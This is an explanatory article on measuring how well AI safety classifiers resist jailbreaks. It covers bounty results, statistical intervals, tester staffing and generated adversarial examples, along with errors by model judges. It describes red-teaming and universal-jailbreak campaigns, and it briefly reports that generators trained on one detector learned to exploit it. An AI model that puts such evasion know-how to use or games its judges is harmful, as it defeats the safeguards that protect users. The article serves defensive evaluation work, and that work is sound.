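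In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public demonstration with eight levels, one question each. The Decoder reported that someone passed all eight within six days, after participants had together sent about 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours. Of the 339 people who eventually took part, four passed every level and one found a universal jailbreak, according to a summary of Anthropic's results. The bounty's testers had found none in two months. The two groups faced different questions, so the comparison is imperfect, but one group's failure to find a jailbreak is evidently weak evidence that the next group will fail too.

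### The January 2026 systems

Cunningham and colleagues later reported human testing of four systems. They counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that get answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's. This standard is looser than requiring answers to all eight questions, so it partly addresses Willison's objection.

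The oldest of the four is the pair of separate input and output classifiers, rebuilt on smaller models than the 2025 prototype used. The newest puts a probe in front of a larger exchange classifier. The probe is a very small classifier that reads the language model's internal activity. The intervals in the last column are calculated from the published counts.

| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 1,000 queries | 95% interval |
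|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output pair | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the newest system and found one vulnerability, which took its finder 30 hours. Nobody got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. On the oldest system, four attacks produced such answers to all eight, after an average of 27 hours each.

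The testers averaged 114 queries an hour on the newest system, or nearly two a minute, which suggests that some were running scripts. Some participants in the 2025 bounty had also used other language models to develop their attacks. "Human" red teaming here means that people chose the strategies, though they may not have typed every message.

### What the counts can establish

The newest system appears 3.7 times as hard to break as the oldest on the published rates, though its rate is calculated from a single vulnerability.

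The number of rare, independent events in a fixed amount of testing follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the probability of seeing exactly k is

e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

The exact 95% interval contains every λ that is reasonably compatible with the observed count. For a count of one, the upper end is the λ at which a tester would see one or none only 2.5% of the time:

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57.

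The lower end is the λ at which a tester would see one or more only 2.5% of the time:

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.025.

Dividing by 198 gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.028 vulnerabilities per thousand queries for the newest system. The same method gives 0.010 to 0.032 for the oldest system, which had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. The newest system's rate could therefore be anywhere from more than a hundred times lower than the oldest system's measured rate to about 50% higher.

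A direct test of the difference starts from the total. Testers found 14 vulnerabilities in the two systems, and 22% of the queries went to the newest. If the two were equally easy to break, each vulnerability would have a 22% chance of turning up in the newest system, so about three of the 14 should have. The probability of one or none is

0.78¹⁴ + 14 × 0.22 × 0.78¹³ ≈ 0.15.

The probability of 0.15, calculated from unrounded shares, means that even with no improvement, a result this favourable would occur about one time in seven. Without the one report of the last vulnerability, the probability would have been about 0.04, and many readers would have called the improvement significant. If testers had doubled their effort on the newest system and found a second vulnerability, keeping the rate the same, the probability would have been about 0.05.

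The evidence that exchange classifiers beat the old pair is somewhat better. The three systems that use them together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and the same test gives a probability of about 0.045. But that grouping was chosen after the results were known, which makes a low probability easier to get.

All these calculations treat queries as independent, but testers often send many variations on one idea, so the intervals are too narrow.

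The exercises also changed between systems. For the last two, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000, paid less for partial attacks and showed testers sample questions with their grading criteria. In the 2025 bounty, testers got the hardest question answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30, so new questions alone could change the rate considerably. Better guidance and higher rewards probably helped testers, so the newest system's advantage may be larger than it looks. An operator comparing releases should keep the questions, rewards and instructions fixed, or run the old system again alongside the new one.

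### Person-weeks per release

The 1,736 hours spent on the newest system come to about 43 person-weeks at 40 hours a week. The 2025 bounty took about 118 person-weeks, with an interval from 81 to 185.

A company that releases a model every month and repeats the smaller exercise each time needs ten full-time testers to cover one domain with eight questions. If each of ten harm categories needed the same effort, the company would need 100 testers for one language alone. To make an improvement as large as the one Anthropic measured barely detectable, it would have to double the exercise, which would double the staff.

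Human testing can also take too long. The 2025 bounty ran for two months, so if models were released monthly, two newer ones would have come out before the results were in.

### How the work gets harder as the classifier improves

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured this in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). Its researchers built a classifier that read short pieces of fiction and flagged any continuation in which a character was injured. They then ran the same loop of attacks and retraining as Dinan's team, with contractors writing the attacks.

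Some contractors also had a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. The table gives the average time to find one adversarial example, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 20 minutes (16–24) | 13 minutes (12–14) |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes (31–67) | 26 minutes (24–29) |

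Training roughly doubled the time per example, and the tool cut that time by 35% to 40%. In a retraining loop, each batch therefore takes longer than the one before. A batch of 1,000 examples, the size Dinan's team used, would take 333 hours against the original classifier and 733 against the retrained one. With the tool, the later batch would take 433 hours, still longer than the first batch without it.

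Time per example also revealed a difference between the classifiers that random testing did not. The team sampled about 100,000 ordinary texts, of which 2,447 described injuries. At the strict thresholds the team had chosen, each of the four classifiers in the series missed two or three of the texts that described injuries.

In Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, the team regrets announcing these gains in such a positive tone. Many contractors had found a simple tactic and kept reusing it, and the team had updated the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool. The team suspects that the classifier mostly learned to recognise signs of those tactics. After publication, a team member took about 40 minutes with the tool to write a plainly violent passage that the classifier failed to flag.

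A rise in minutes per example mainly shows that one group of testers, with its own habits, is finding the work harder. An operator can reduce this problem by bringing in new testers and by retraining the classifier after small batches of examples, so that overused tactics stop working.

### Language, expertise and harm to testers

Testers' hours aren't interchangeable, because testers speak different languages. Someone who speaks only English can't write a convincing threat in Turkish or judge whether a translated one still reads as a threat. Machine translation helps with the writing, but a fluent speaker still has to check the result. The earlier illustrative budget covers 20 languages, so an operator needs at least 20 such speakers, and more if a second speaker reviews each text.

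Specialist subjects cause a similar problem. Anthropic selected its bounty applicants for effort, skill and ethics, which a language model judged from their written answers. A person can be very good at getting past a classifier without knowing whether the chemistry in the resulting answer is correct. To address this, Anthropic had a model grade the answers testers obtained and told them which ones had passed. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this grading had trouble distinguishing harmless knowledge from information that would really help someone make a weapon. An expert reviewer would presumably do better, but there are few experts in nerve agents and their time is limited.

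The material can also harm the people who read it. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, report that reviewing their test results exposed them to accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. An AI system had written the attacks in that study, but people still had to read the results. If a generator produces ten times as many candidates and people judge them all, the reviewers' exposure rises tenfold.

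A 40-hour week of testing is therefore an optimistic assumption for the worst categories. An operator will probably need to shorten shifts, rotate testers between topics and let them decline some kinds of material, all of which raise the number of people needed per release. It can also send reviewers only a sample of the clear cases, so that they have more time for candidates on which automated judges disagree.

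### How instructions steer the search

Testers look for what their instructions describe. Redwood Research told its contractors to write text that described an injury but got the lowest possible score from the classifier. The contractors wrote borderline cases, in which a character might have been hurt earlier, because those were the easiest way to get a low score. The team blames its instructions and thinks that rewarding contractors for the classifier's most blatant misses would have produced more useful examples.

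The contractors also overestimated how much of their work was injurious. They could submit only texts they believed were injurious, but labellers marked only 46% of the 1,492 handwritten examples used for training as injurious.

Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 published red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions differed in 13 ways, including their length, the range of harms they covered and whether they had examples. Some testers received only an instruction to make the system behave badly, while others received a full list of harms with criteria for each.

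The team then tested how the wording of instructions affected the attacks. It took instructions from five real exercises with human testers and rewrote them into 45 versions, which varied the type of harm and how precisely they described it. An AI attacker used each version to attack five language models, and another model judged the 20,812 usable results. The attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of attacks and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7% when they didn't. Short and long instructions both led to more successful attacks than medium-length ones.

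Describing the target more precisely had no consistent effect on the success rate. For physical harm, the rate fell from 14.6% with the broadest description to 12.5% with the narrowest. For psychological harm, it rose from 20.7% to 22.7%, with a dip to 16.0% in between.

These results come from AI attackers and language models, so they may not carry over to people testing classifiers. The figures for examples and definitions are also less certain than the sample size suggests. Some of the five original instructions had examples and others didn't, so any other difference among the five could explain the figures. A lower success rate also isn't always worse, because a definition may stop testers from submitting texts that fall outside the policy, which helps whoever has to judge them.

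If the testers' instructions mention only threats and slurs, the operator can't learn anything about fraud from a low fraud count. An auditor who receives a miss count should also ask for the instructions and the reward rules.

### What bounties and competitions add

The arithmetic so far assumes a salaried team, but bounties and open competitions let a company draw on thousands of people and pay mainly for results. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the 2025 bounty, or about $20 for each estimated hour, and most participants would have earned nothing. At that rate, the 1,736 hours for the newest system would have cost about $35,000, which a large developer could easily afford every month.

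Competitions also find talent that a company wouldn't think to hire. The security company Gray Swan runs an online Arena in which people compete for prizes by making AI models break their rules. The best performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). In October 2026 the company began its largest competition so far, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. This competition tests AI agents, but the same people could test safety classifiers.

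The supply of such people is limited. The Arena's community has about 15,000 members and hasn't shrunk, but Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that it would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep people engaged. He also said that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did. That reason applies less to a classifier that scores single messages. But all the large developers are recruiting from roughly the same pool, and if each held monthly competitions, they would soon be competing for the same people's time.

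Prizes also influence what people work on. In the 2025 bounty, people found it more profitable to exploit the grader than to defeat the classifiers. Competitors also have little reason to spend time on a dull category or a language with a small prize, so a competition will leave gaps that the operator must fill another way. A competition works best as a deep search of the few harms that matter most.

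### Do people find new strategies first?

The strongest case for human testers is that a person can invent a kind of attack that no program was set up to try. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. For the automated tests in their 2025 paper, Sharma and colleagues combined published jailbreaks, techniques their own testers had discovered and mechanical changes to the text. Classifiers cut the attacks' success rate from 86% to under 5%, and no single technique worked on all ten questions. The team took that as a sign of protection against universal jailbreaks, but a person later found one in the public demonstration.

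The company's program for generating attacks also started from descriptions of known jailbreaks. People supplied the ideas and the program generated variations on them, so it is unsurprising that people came up with new ideas first. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human testing because developers who rely only on synthetic tests may tune a classifier to a limited set of cases. They base this advice on experience rather than a controlled comparison.

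Other evidence favors combining human testers with automated tools. In the bounty for the system with two exchange classifiers in sequence, no attack got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, but needed considerable effort and automated tools. It isn't possible to say how much of their success came from expertise rather than the tools.

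Redwood Research's experience from 2022 is clearer evidence in favour of human testers. Its researchers used the same tool as the contractors but found more blatant misses because they searched differently. The team also tried and failed to train a language model to write adversarial examples. Language models have improved so much since then that this failure is weak evidence of what a generator can do in 2026.

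A fair comparison would give people and programs the same classifier, judge and budget, and would count distinct strategies as well as misses. None of these exercises did that, so the claim that people are first to find new strategies is plausible but not well measured, and it could stop being true as attacking models improve. Even if the claim holds, programs would still be needed to try each new strategy in every language and harm category, and again on the next release.

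Redwood's project contains an early attempt at that division of labour. The team had GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, paraphrase the contractors' examples, and kept only the paraphrases that the classifier passed. That added 12,514 texts to the training set, more than eight for each handwritten one. But labellers judged only 21% of them injurious, compared with 46% of the handwritten examples. A working classifier passes paraphrases that no longer contain an injury, so the filter tended to keep them. After labelling, the team had about 2,600 confirmed examples from GPT-3 and about 690 from people, a ratio of less than four to one.

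## Decide what counts as a useful generated example

A generator can produce thousands of texts in an hour, but as Redwood's paraphrases showed, most of those that get past a classifier may be harmless. Anyone running a generator therefore needs a rule for which texts count as useful. Lal and colleagues proposed a rule with three conditions and measured how often texts from several generators met it.

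### Three conditions

Start with a harmful text x, the seed, from which the generator writes a new text u. The new text counts if

1. it is still harmful,
2. the classifier passes it as harmless, and
3. it shows a harm dimension, such as threat or identity attack, that the seed lacks.

The first two conditions are the ones that define an adversarial example. The third is new. In symbols, with D for the set of harm dimensions in a text, it reads

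D(u) ⊃ D(x),

which requires D(u) to contain everything in D(x) and something more. An insult that gains a threat meets it, but an insult that becomes a threat with no insult left strictly does not. In their experiment, Lal and colleagues used a looser test and counted any text with the missing dimension. That seems more sensible, because an operator looking for threats has no reason to insist on an insult as well.

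The third condition guards against mode collapse, a generator's tendency to repeat the few kinds of example that have already worked. Without it, a generator could find one weakness and score well with 500 variations on it. But variations that the classifier misses still belong in any estimate of its miss rate, so for each text an operator should record separately whether it meets each of the three conditions.

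### The experiment

The seeds came from CivilComments, a collection of forum comments that crowd workers rated for toxicity. The portion that Lal and colleagues used has 97,320 comments, 7,671 of them toxic. Most of the toxic comments are insults (5,769), followed by identity attacks (664), obscene comments (525), threats (224) and sexually explicit comments (201).

For each of these five dimensions, the team

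1. held the dimension out and drew 25 toxic seeds that did not show it;
2. had each method generate new texts from the seeds;
3. sent the texts to the Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, and recorded the share it got wrong (adversarial success);
4. asked PaLM 2, a Google language model, whether each text showed the held-out dimension, and recorded the share that did (dimensional diversity);
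5. counted the texts that passed both tests.

The simplest methods altered individual words. WordNet, for example, replaced words with synonyms from the thesaurus of that name. Polyjuice rewrote comments with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, using preset types of change such as negation. Two other methods had PaLM 2 rewrite the seed, either directly (Rewrite) or after explaining why it was toxic (Self-Refine).

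The team's own method, Discover-Adapt, first collects types of toxicity by asking PaLM 2 either what is wrong with the seed or what kinds of toxicity occur on forums generally. It then has PaLM 2 rewrite the seed to fit one of those types.

Each cell gives adversarial success, dimensional diversity and the share of texts with both, in per cent.

| Held-out dimension | WordNet | Polyjuice | Discover-Adapt |
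|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 6.0 / 10.0 / 0.0 | 43.6 / 7.4 / 2.8 | 21.6 / 26.0 / 5.0 |
| Sexually explicit | 20.0 / 16.0 / 0.0 | 46.2 / 8.1 / 0.0 | 31.5 / 14.1 / 3.5 |
| Insult | 16.0 / 24.0 / 0.0 | 35.1 / 5.1 / 0.0 | 26.2 / 18.5 / 3.6 |
| Obscene | 18.0 / 34.0 / 2.0 | 47.8 / 13.8 / 0.8 | 32.4 / 17.6 / 1.2 |
| Threat | 12.0 / 18.0 / 0.0 | 48.6 / 13.2 / 5.4 | 21.6 / 14.0 / 2.6 |

Polyjuice had the highest adversarial success rate, 48.6%, and the highest share of texts that met both criteria, 5.4%. In a separate comparison on identity attacks, Self-Refine fooled the classifier more often, 57.2% of the time, but none of its sampled texts was also an identity attack.

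These are averages over ten random samples of 50 texts, so 5.4% is fewer than three texts in 50. Discover-Adapt reaches 5.0% on identity attacks and Polyjuice 2.8%, but Discover-Adapt's standard deviation is 3.8 points, so its lead is weak evidence that it is the better method. Its adversarial success on threats has the same mean and standard deviation as its figure for identity attacks, so one of the two may be a copying error.

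In all 15 cells, the share of examples that are both successful and diverse is lower than it would be if success and diversity were unrelated. For Polyjuice on obscene comments, the expected share is 6.6% (47.8% × 13.8%), but the measured share is 0.8%. This is probably because text that plainly shows a second kind of harm gives the classifier a second chance to catch it. Making a generator better at fooling the classifier may therefore do little for discovery.

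### Two common failures

Lal and colleagues describe two frequent errors in Discover-Adapt's output. In the first, the model only paraphrases the seed. In their example, it replaces a swear word with a milder one and changes almost nothing else. The paraphrase adds no new dimension, and it is debatable whether it is still toxic.

That second problem could affect all the success figures. The team reports no human check of the generated texts' labels, so any text that Perspective passed counted as a success, even if the rewriting had removed the harm. A model asked to make toxicity harder to detect can succeed by making the comment less toxic, so the published success rates are best read as upper limits.

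In the second common failure, the model doesn't produce the requested type of harm. When asked to turn an insult into spam, it wrote another insult. Lal and colleagues point out that people would find this hard too, because some seeds have no natural connection to some kinds of harm. An operator can let the generator discard a seed that doesn't fit.

Discover-Adapt also had more help than its name suggests, because the held-out dimension was missing from the seeds but still appeared in the generator's instructions. Its list of toxicity types from PaLM 2 includes "threat", and about half the other entries are prejudices such as racism or ageism, which are forms of identity attack. This probably helps explain why it did best on identity attacks. When it drew five types at random from the list, 26% of its texts were identity attacks, compared with 13.4% when it took the types from the seed.

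### How far to trust the diversity figures

The team checked PaLM 2's judgments against human labels on CivilComments, using samples in which half the comments had the dimension being judged. PaLM 2 was right 76% of the time for insults, 79% for threats, 84% for identity attacks, 85% for obscenity and 86% for sexually explicit comments. The team considered this accurate enough to rely on.

Errors by the judge, PaLM 2, could account for most of WordNet's apparent diversity. Swapping synonyms should almost never turn an insult into a threat, yet WordNet had the highest diversity of the three methods on four of the five dimensions. If PaLM 2's errors were evenly split, it would wrongly label about 21% of texts without a threat as threatening, and WordNet's diversity score for threats was 18%. For insults, both figures are 24%.

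But the errors can't have been evenly split for every method. Polyjuice scored only 5.1% on insults, which would be impossible if the judge flagged a quarter of insult-free texts as insults. The judge's mistakes evidently depend on who or what wrote the text, so a single accuracy figure from human-written comments can't correct for them.

The dimensions are also hard to apply consistently. The paper uses the same successful rewrite as an example twice, labeling the seed an identity attack in one place and treating identity attack as the dimension the seed lacked in the other. Lal and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a separate dimension is subjective, and recommend a set of human judgments to evaluate against.

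### What a 2024 toxicity test can't settle

PaLM 2 is several generations old, so 5.4% is a poor forecast of what a 2026 generator would achieve. The test also concerned rude forum comments, where the harm is often visible in the wording, whereas a request for weapons instructions can be polite. The paper doesn't state the threshold for turning Perspective's score into a verdict, and a different threshold would change every success rate.

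The "unseen" dimensions were also unseen only in a limited sense, because Perspective's developers already knew about threats, insults and identity attacks and scored them separately. Holding out a known category is a practical way to simulate discovery, since the tester can check the answer, but it can't show whether a generator would find a harm that nobody has yet named. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) similarly notes that benchmarks measure harms people have already defined. Its red team therefore explores unfamiliar capabilities first, such as a model's ability to persuade, and builds tests for them afterwards.

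Nobody will be able to repeat the original experiment after 31 December 2026, the Perspective API's last day. Jigsaw announced the date in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* and is offering no help with migration.

Repeating it was already difficult. Lal and colleagues called Perspective "open and reproducible", but *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service, reports that Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public changelog. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Lal's team also gave its successful attacks to Perspective's developers for further training, so a rerun would probably have tested a classifier already trained on them.

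Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, but an operator can't use the archive to score newly generated texts. An operator who wants to run this kind of test should choose a classifier with downloadable weights and record the exact version.

### Later tests of unseen categories

Researchers have since tried to measure discovery in other ways, though mostly with language models as the target. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write attacks for one set of goals, then tested it on goals that were not in its training. Its success rate rose from 34% to 85% on the familiar goals and from 21% to 29% on the unfamiliar ones, although a version trained against a different target model reached 38% on the unfamiliar goals.

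The NVIDIA team scored the familiar goals with a model judge and the unfamiliar ones with separate detectors, mostly programmed rules, so the 85% and the 29% are not on the same scale. But each before-and-after comparison used the same scoring method throughout, and it seems clear that much of the training didn't carry over.

For some unfamiliar goals, no attempt succeeded. The program that expanded each goal into instructions had changed the goal's meaning, so the generator's attempts didn't match what the detector was checking for. The same could easily happen in a classifier test if the generator and the judge use different definitions of a category such as harassment.

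A user of this system still has to describe the new goal in words, so the results show whether a generator can produce examples of a category that a person has already thought of. This is useful when a policy changes, but it doesn't show whether the generator can discover new categories. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) takes a similar approach on a larger scale, generating tests from the names of 314 risk categories. It also checks whether each test is still relevant to its category, which should catch failures like the insult that was supposed to be spam.

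*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to counting discoveries. With the same number of queries, the team's program found 47 vulnerabilities in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and human experts found 12. The team judged 12 of the program's attack patterns to be new. These are the developers' own figures, and even by their count, most of the vulnerabilities were not new patterns.

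Feffer and colleagues call the range of harms an exercise covers "a design decision rather than a discovery". A category list limits a generator much as instructions limit human testers, so readers can learn little from a claim that a generator found something new unless they know which list it started from.

### What judge errors do to the count

The first and third conditions need a judge, and a generator's output is usually too large for people to judge all of it.

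Suppose a generator writes 10,000 candidates and 5% are useful. The judge accepts 80% of the useful texts (its sensitivity) and rejects 95% of the others (its specificity).

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not useful | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

The judge classifies 94% of the candidates correctly, but more than half of those it accepts are not useful. A report based on its verdicts would put the useful share at 8.75%.

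The problem gets worse as useful examples become rarer, which should happen as the classifier improves. If only 1% are useful, the judge accepts 80 useful examples and 495 that are not. The true rate has fallen by four-fifths, but the reported rate has fallen by only about a third, to 5.75%. If the generator produced nothing useful, the reported rate would still be 5%.

Lal's figures could contain some of this error. Suppose a method fools the classifier 48.6% of the time, and the judge wrongly labels 10% of texts as having the new dimension. Even if none of the texts had it, nearly 5% would appear to meet both conditions. Polyjuice's zeros on two dimensions show that the error wasn't always that large, but the 5.4% on threats could be mostly judge error.

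A judge like this can still save a lot of work. At two minutes a text, people would need 333 hours to check all 10,000 candidates, but only about 29 hours to check the 875 that the judge accepted. They would confirm 400 examples and lose the 100 that the judge wrongly rejected. The judge works well as a filter here, as long as nobody reports the 875 as the result.

### Correcting the count

The tester can also correct the total without checking every accepted text. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an adjustment that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Let θ be the true useful share, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The judge accepts a share s of the useful texts and a share 1 − c of the others, so the share it accepts overall is

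p = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

In the example,

θ = (0.0875 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5%.

The tester has to estimate s and c from a calibration set, which is a sample of texts that both people and the judge have labelled. When useful texts are rare, a small error in specificity can greatly change the estimated useful share. The same 875 acceptances would imply a useful share of 3.7% if the true specificity were 94%, and 6.3% if it were 96%.

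With 100 useful and 100 other texts in the calibration set, the variance formula from Lee and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0% to 10.5% for the useful share, which is too wide to be of much use. With 180 useful and 1,800 other texts, the interval narrows to roughly 3.5% to 6.5%. The second set deliberately has ten times as many texts that aren't useful, because most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's errors on those texts. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot set first, perhaps ten of each kind, and using its error rates to choose the split.

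The correction still works if the share of useful texts differs between the calibration set and the test, but it assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. WordNet and Polyjuice show that this assumption can be very doubtful. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises against sharing one calibration set across models without a good reason, and warns that a small remaining bias can make the worse of two nearly tied models look better. A tester comparing two generators should calibrate the judge on the output of each.

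A calibration set also needs to include texts the judge rejected. Checking only the 875 accepted texts would show that 46% are useful, but would miss the 100 useful texts the judge rejected. A random sample of 1,000 rejected texts would contain only about 11 of these. An operator can find more by oversampling texts the judge classified with low confidence, as long as it corrects for the oversampling when it calculates the rates.

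### How model judges perform on adversarial text

Published estimates of judges' reliability vary widely, even for the same judge. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) reports that HarmBench's judge agrees with people about as well as GPT-4 does. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judge right only 45% of the time on one model's answers to plain harmful requests.

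The second study compared four judges with human labels on 6,642 answers that four open language models gave to several kinds of attack. On samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Changing the threshold didn't help. One judge's score for ranking harmful answers above harmless ones ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

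The choice of answers explains much of the disagreement. To save labelling costs, the researchers kept only answers that another automatic judge had already flagged. This removed the obvious refusals, which any judge would get right and which raise accuracy in ordinary tests. So the result doesn't mean these judges are wrong about half of everything they see. But people testing a classifier also look mainly at texts that have passed a filter, so the lower figures are probably more relevant.

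By the study's counts, people considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful (22%), so the first judge was wrong about nearly four in five. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but it also reports that ratings at the harmless end of the scale were the most common, which supports the counts.

Repeated attempts make this worse. One attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps an answer that the judge flags. With that many attempts, it will eventually find one that the judge flags wrongly, even if the model never says anything harmful. After correction for judge errors, the attack that had looked strongest on one model turned out to be the weakest. A generator that keeps whatever its judge accepts has the same problem, and will look more successful the longer it runs.

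Adding judges helps less when they make the same mistakes. If a second judge had the same error rates as the first but made its mistakes independently, it would accept 320 of the 400 useful texts that the first judge accepted and about 24 of the 475 others, so 93% of the remaining texts would be useful. But if it repeated half of the first judge's false acceptances, about 238 of the others would remain, and only 57% of the remaining texts would be useful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests that shared mistakes are common. In the three cases with full figures, when all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining one was right only 17% to 30% of the time, well below its usual accuracy.

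The judge also needs a separate check in each language. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites work on fact-checking in which model judges had limited accuracy and often gave no verdict, especially outside widely used languages. A judge calibrated on English threats may be nearly useless for Turkish ones.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a written list of criteria that the judge applies to each text. It makes the judge's decisions easier to inspect, but someone still has to choose the criteria. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the human labellers used a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance. They counted an answer as harmful if it reached the third point or higher, even if its instructions wouldn't work. Anthropic's graders awarded points for specific facts. A compliant but useless answer about making a weapon would count as harmful under the first standard but not the second.

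The operator's policy should determine what counts as a miss for a safety classifier. If the classifier allows useless weapons instructions, that is a miss under a policy that forbids any attempt to provide them, but not under one that forbids only information that would help.

A rubric for generated examples should have separate items for whether the text breaks the policy, which clause it breaks, and which harm dimensions it shows. It should not include whether the text would fool a classifier, because running the classifier will show that. A judge that has to give a single quality score may reward fluent, inventive text that is harmless.

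Padmakumar and colleagues had a large language model write a rubric for each goal. This saves time when there are hundreds of categories, but a person should still compare each rubric with the policy, because an error in a rubric affects every text in its category.

### Why one safety classifier shouldn't judge tests of another

A safety classifier used to judge a test of another classifier has to recognise the texts that such systems tend to miss. Safety classifiers are still appealing as judges because they are fast and already produce a harm label. Two of the four judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Llama Guard 3 and Aegis-Guard, are safety classifiers.

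In the extreme case, the classifier under test also labels the generated examples. Every text it passes then counts as harmless, so the test never records a miss. Using a different classifier to label them avoids this but can still hide a large share of the misses.

Suppose a test contains 1,000 harmful texts and 9,000 harmless ones, and the classifier misses 100 of the harmful texts. A second classifier, trained on similar data, serves as the judge. It catches 80% of harmful texts in general but only 30 of those 100, because the two classifiers miss many of the same texts. It also wrongly flags 90 of the harmless texts that the first classifier correctly passed. The tester records 120 misses, which is close to the true 100, but 90 of them are false and 70 real misses are absent. If the operator retrains on these results, the classifier will learn to flag harmless text and will still miss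 the 70 harmful texts that the judge also missed.

Hartmann and colleagues describe a similar problem with Perspective on a large scale. Researchers trained new systems on its scores, then evaluated those systems against Perspective or against benchmarks it had labelled. A system that had copied Perspective's errors scored well because the reference labels contained the same errors. Perspective tended to flag harmless comments that mentioned gay people and to miss veiled hatred, and such a test would reveal neither fault.

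Lal's experiment avoided the direct version of this problem because Perspective was the target and PaLM 2 judged the dimensions. But PaLM 2 also wrote many of the texts. If it applied an unusual definition of a threat, it would have written texts that fit that definition and then approved them.

The NVIDIA team separated the two roles more carefully, rewarding its generator with one judge in training and using different detectors for the unfamiliar goals. In early experiments, generators trained directly on a single detector's verdicts more often learned to exploit the detector and wrote simpler attacks. Oddly, letting the target model judge attacks on itself during training generally worked better than using a fixed small model. So a judge that is also the target may be good enough to guide a search, as long as an independent judge measures the result.

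Full independence is difficult when so many systems learn from the same public data. The best available check is to have people label a random sample, seeing the policy but not the classifier's verdict. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them. They also want researchers to publish the settings and instructions of any language model used as a judge, which would let an auditor at least rerun the judge on a new sample.

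### Ways to measure novelty

Even with a perfect judge of harm, the tester has to decide which texts a generated example must differ from to count as new. Lal and colleagues compared each text with 25 seeds. An operator will usually care more about whether it differs from all earlier findings and from the classifier's training data, because a threat that differs from the seeds may still closely match examples the classifier was trained on.

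Labelled categories are the easiest measure to explain. Wei and colleagues define coverage as the share of categories with at least one finding above a set score:

coverage = categories with a finding / all categories.

Counting the policy categories with at least one finding shows which parts of the policy a test has reached. But because one finding is enough to cover a category, a single judge error can cover it falsely. If the judge wrongly accepts 5% of useless texts, 100 such texts in a category have a 99% chance of producing at least one false finding. A tester can also raise the count by splitting one category into several. Broad categories hide real novelty, because a new kind of threat doesn't raise the count if the test has already found another threat in the same category.

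Embedding distance doesn't need categories. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, placing texts with similar meanings close together. Cosine similarity then compares the directions of two such lists, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

Padmakumar and colleagues measured diversity as the average similarity between all pairs of attacks on the same goal, so a lower average means more variety. By that measure, the trained models' successful attacks were on average slightly less varied than the untrained model's.

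Average similarity can be a misleading measure of variety. Suppose a set of 100 texts contains only two distinct sentences, each copied 50 times, and the two sentences have a similarity of 0. The average over all pairs is about 0.49. A set of 100 different texts, each moderately similar to the others, could have the same average, so the two sets would appear equally varied.

Changing the subject is an even easier way to raise the score. Rewriting the same threat to be about football, cooking and taxes gives three distant embeddings, although the classifier may miss all three for the same reason. The opposite error occurs when adding one word turns an insult into an identity attack, because the embeddings of the two texts will be nearly identical.

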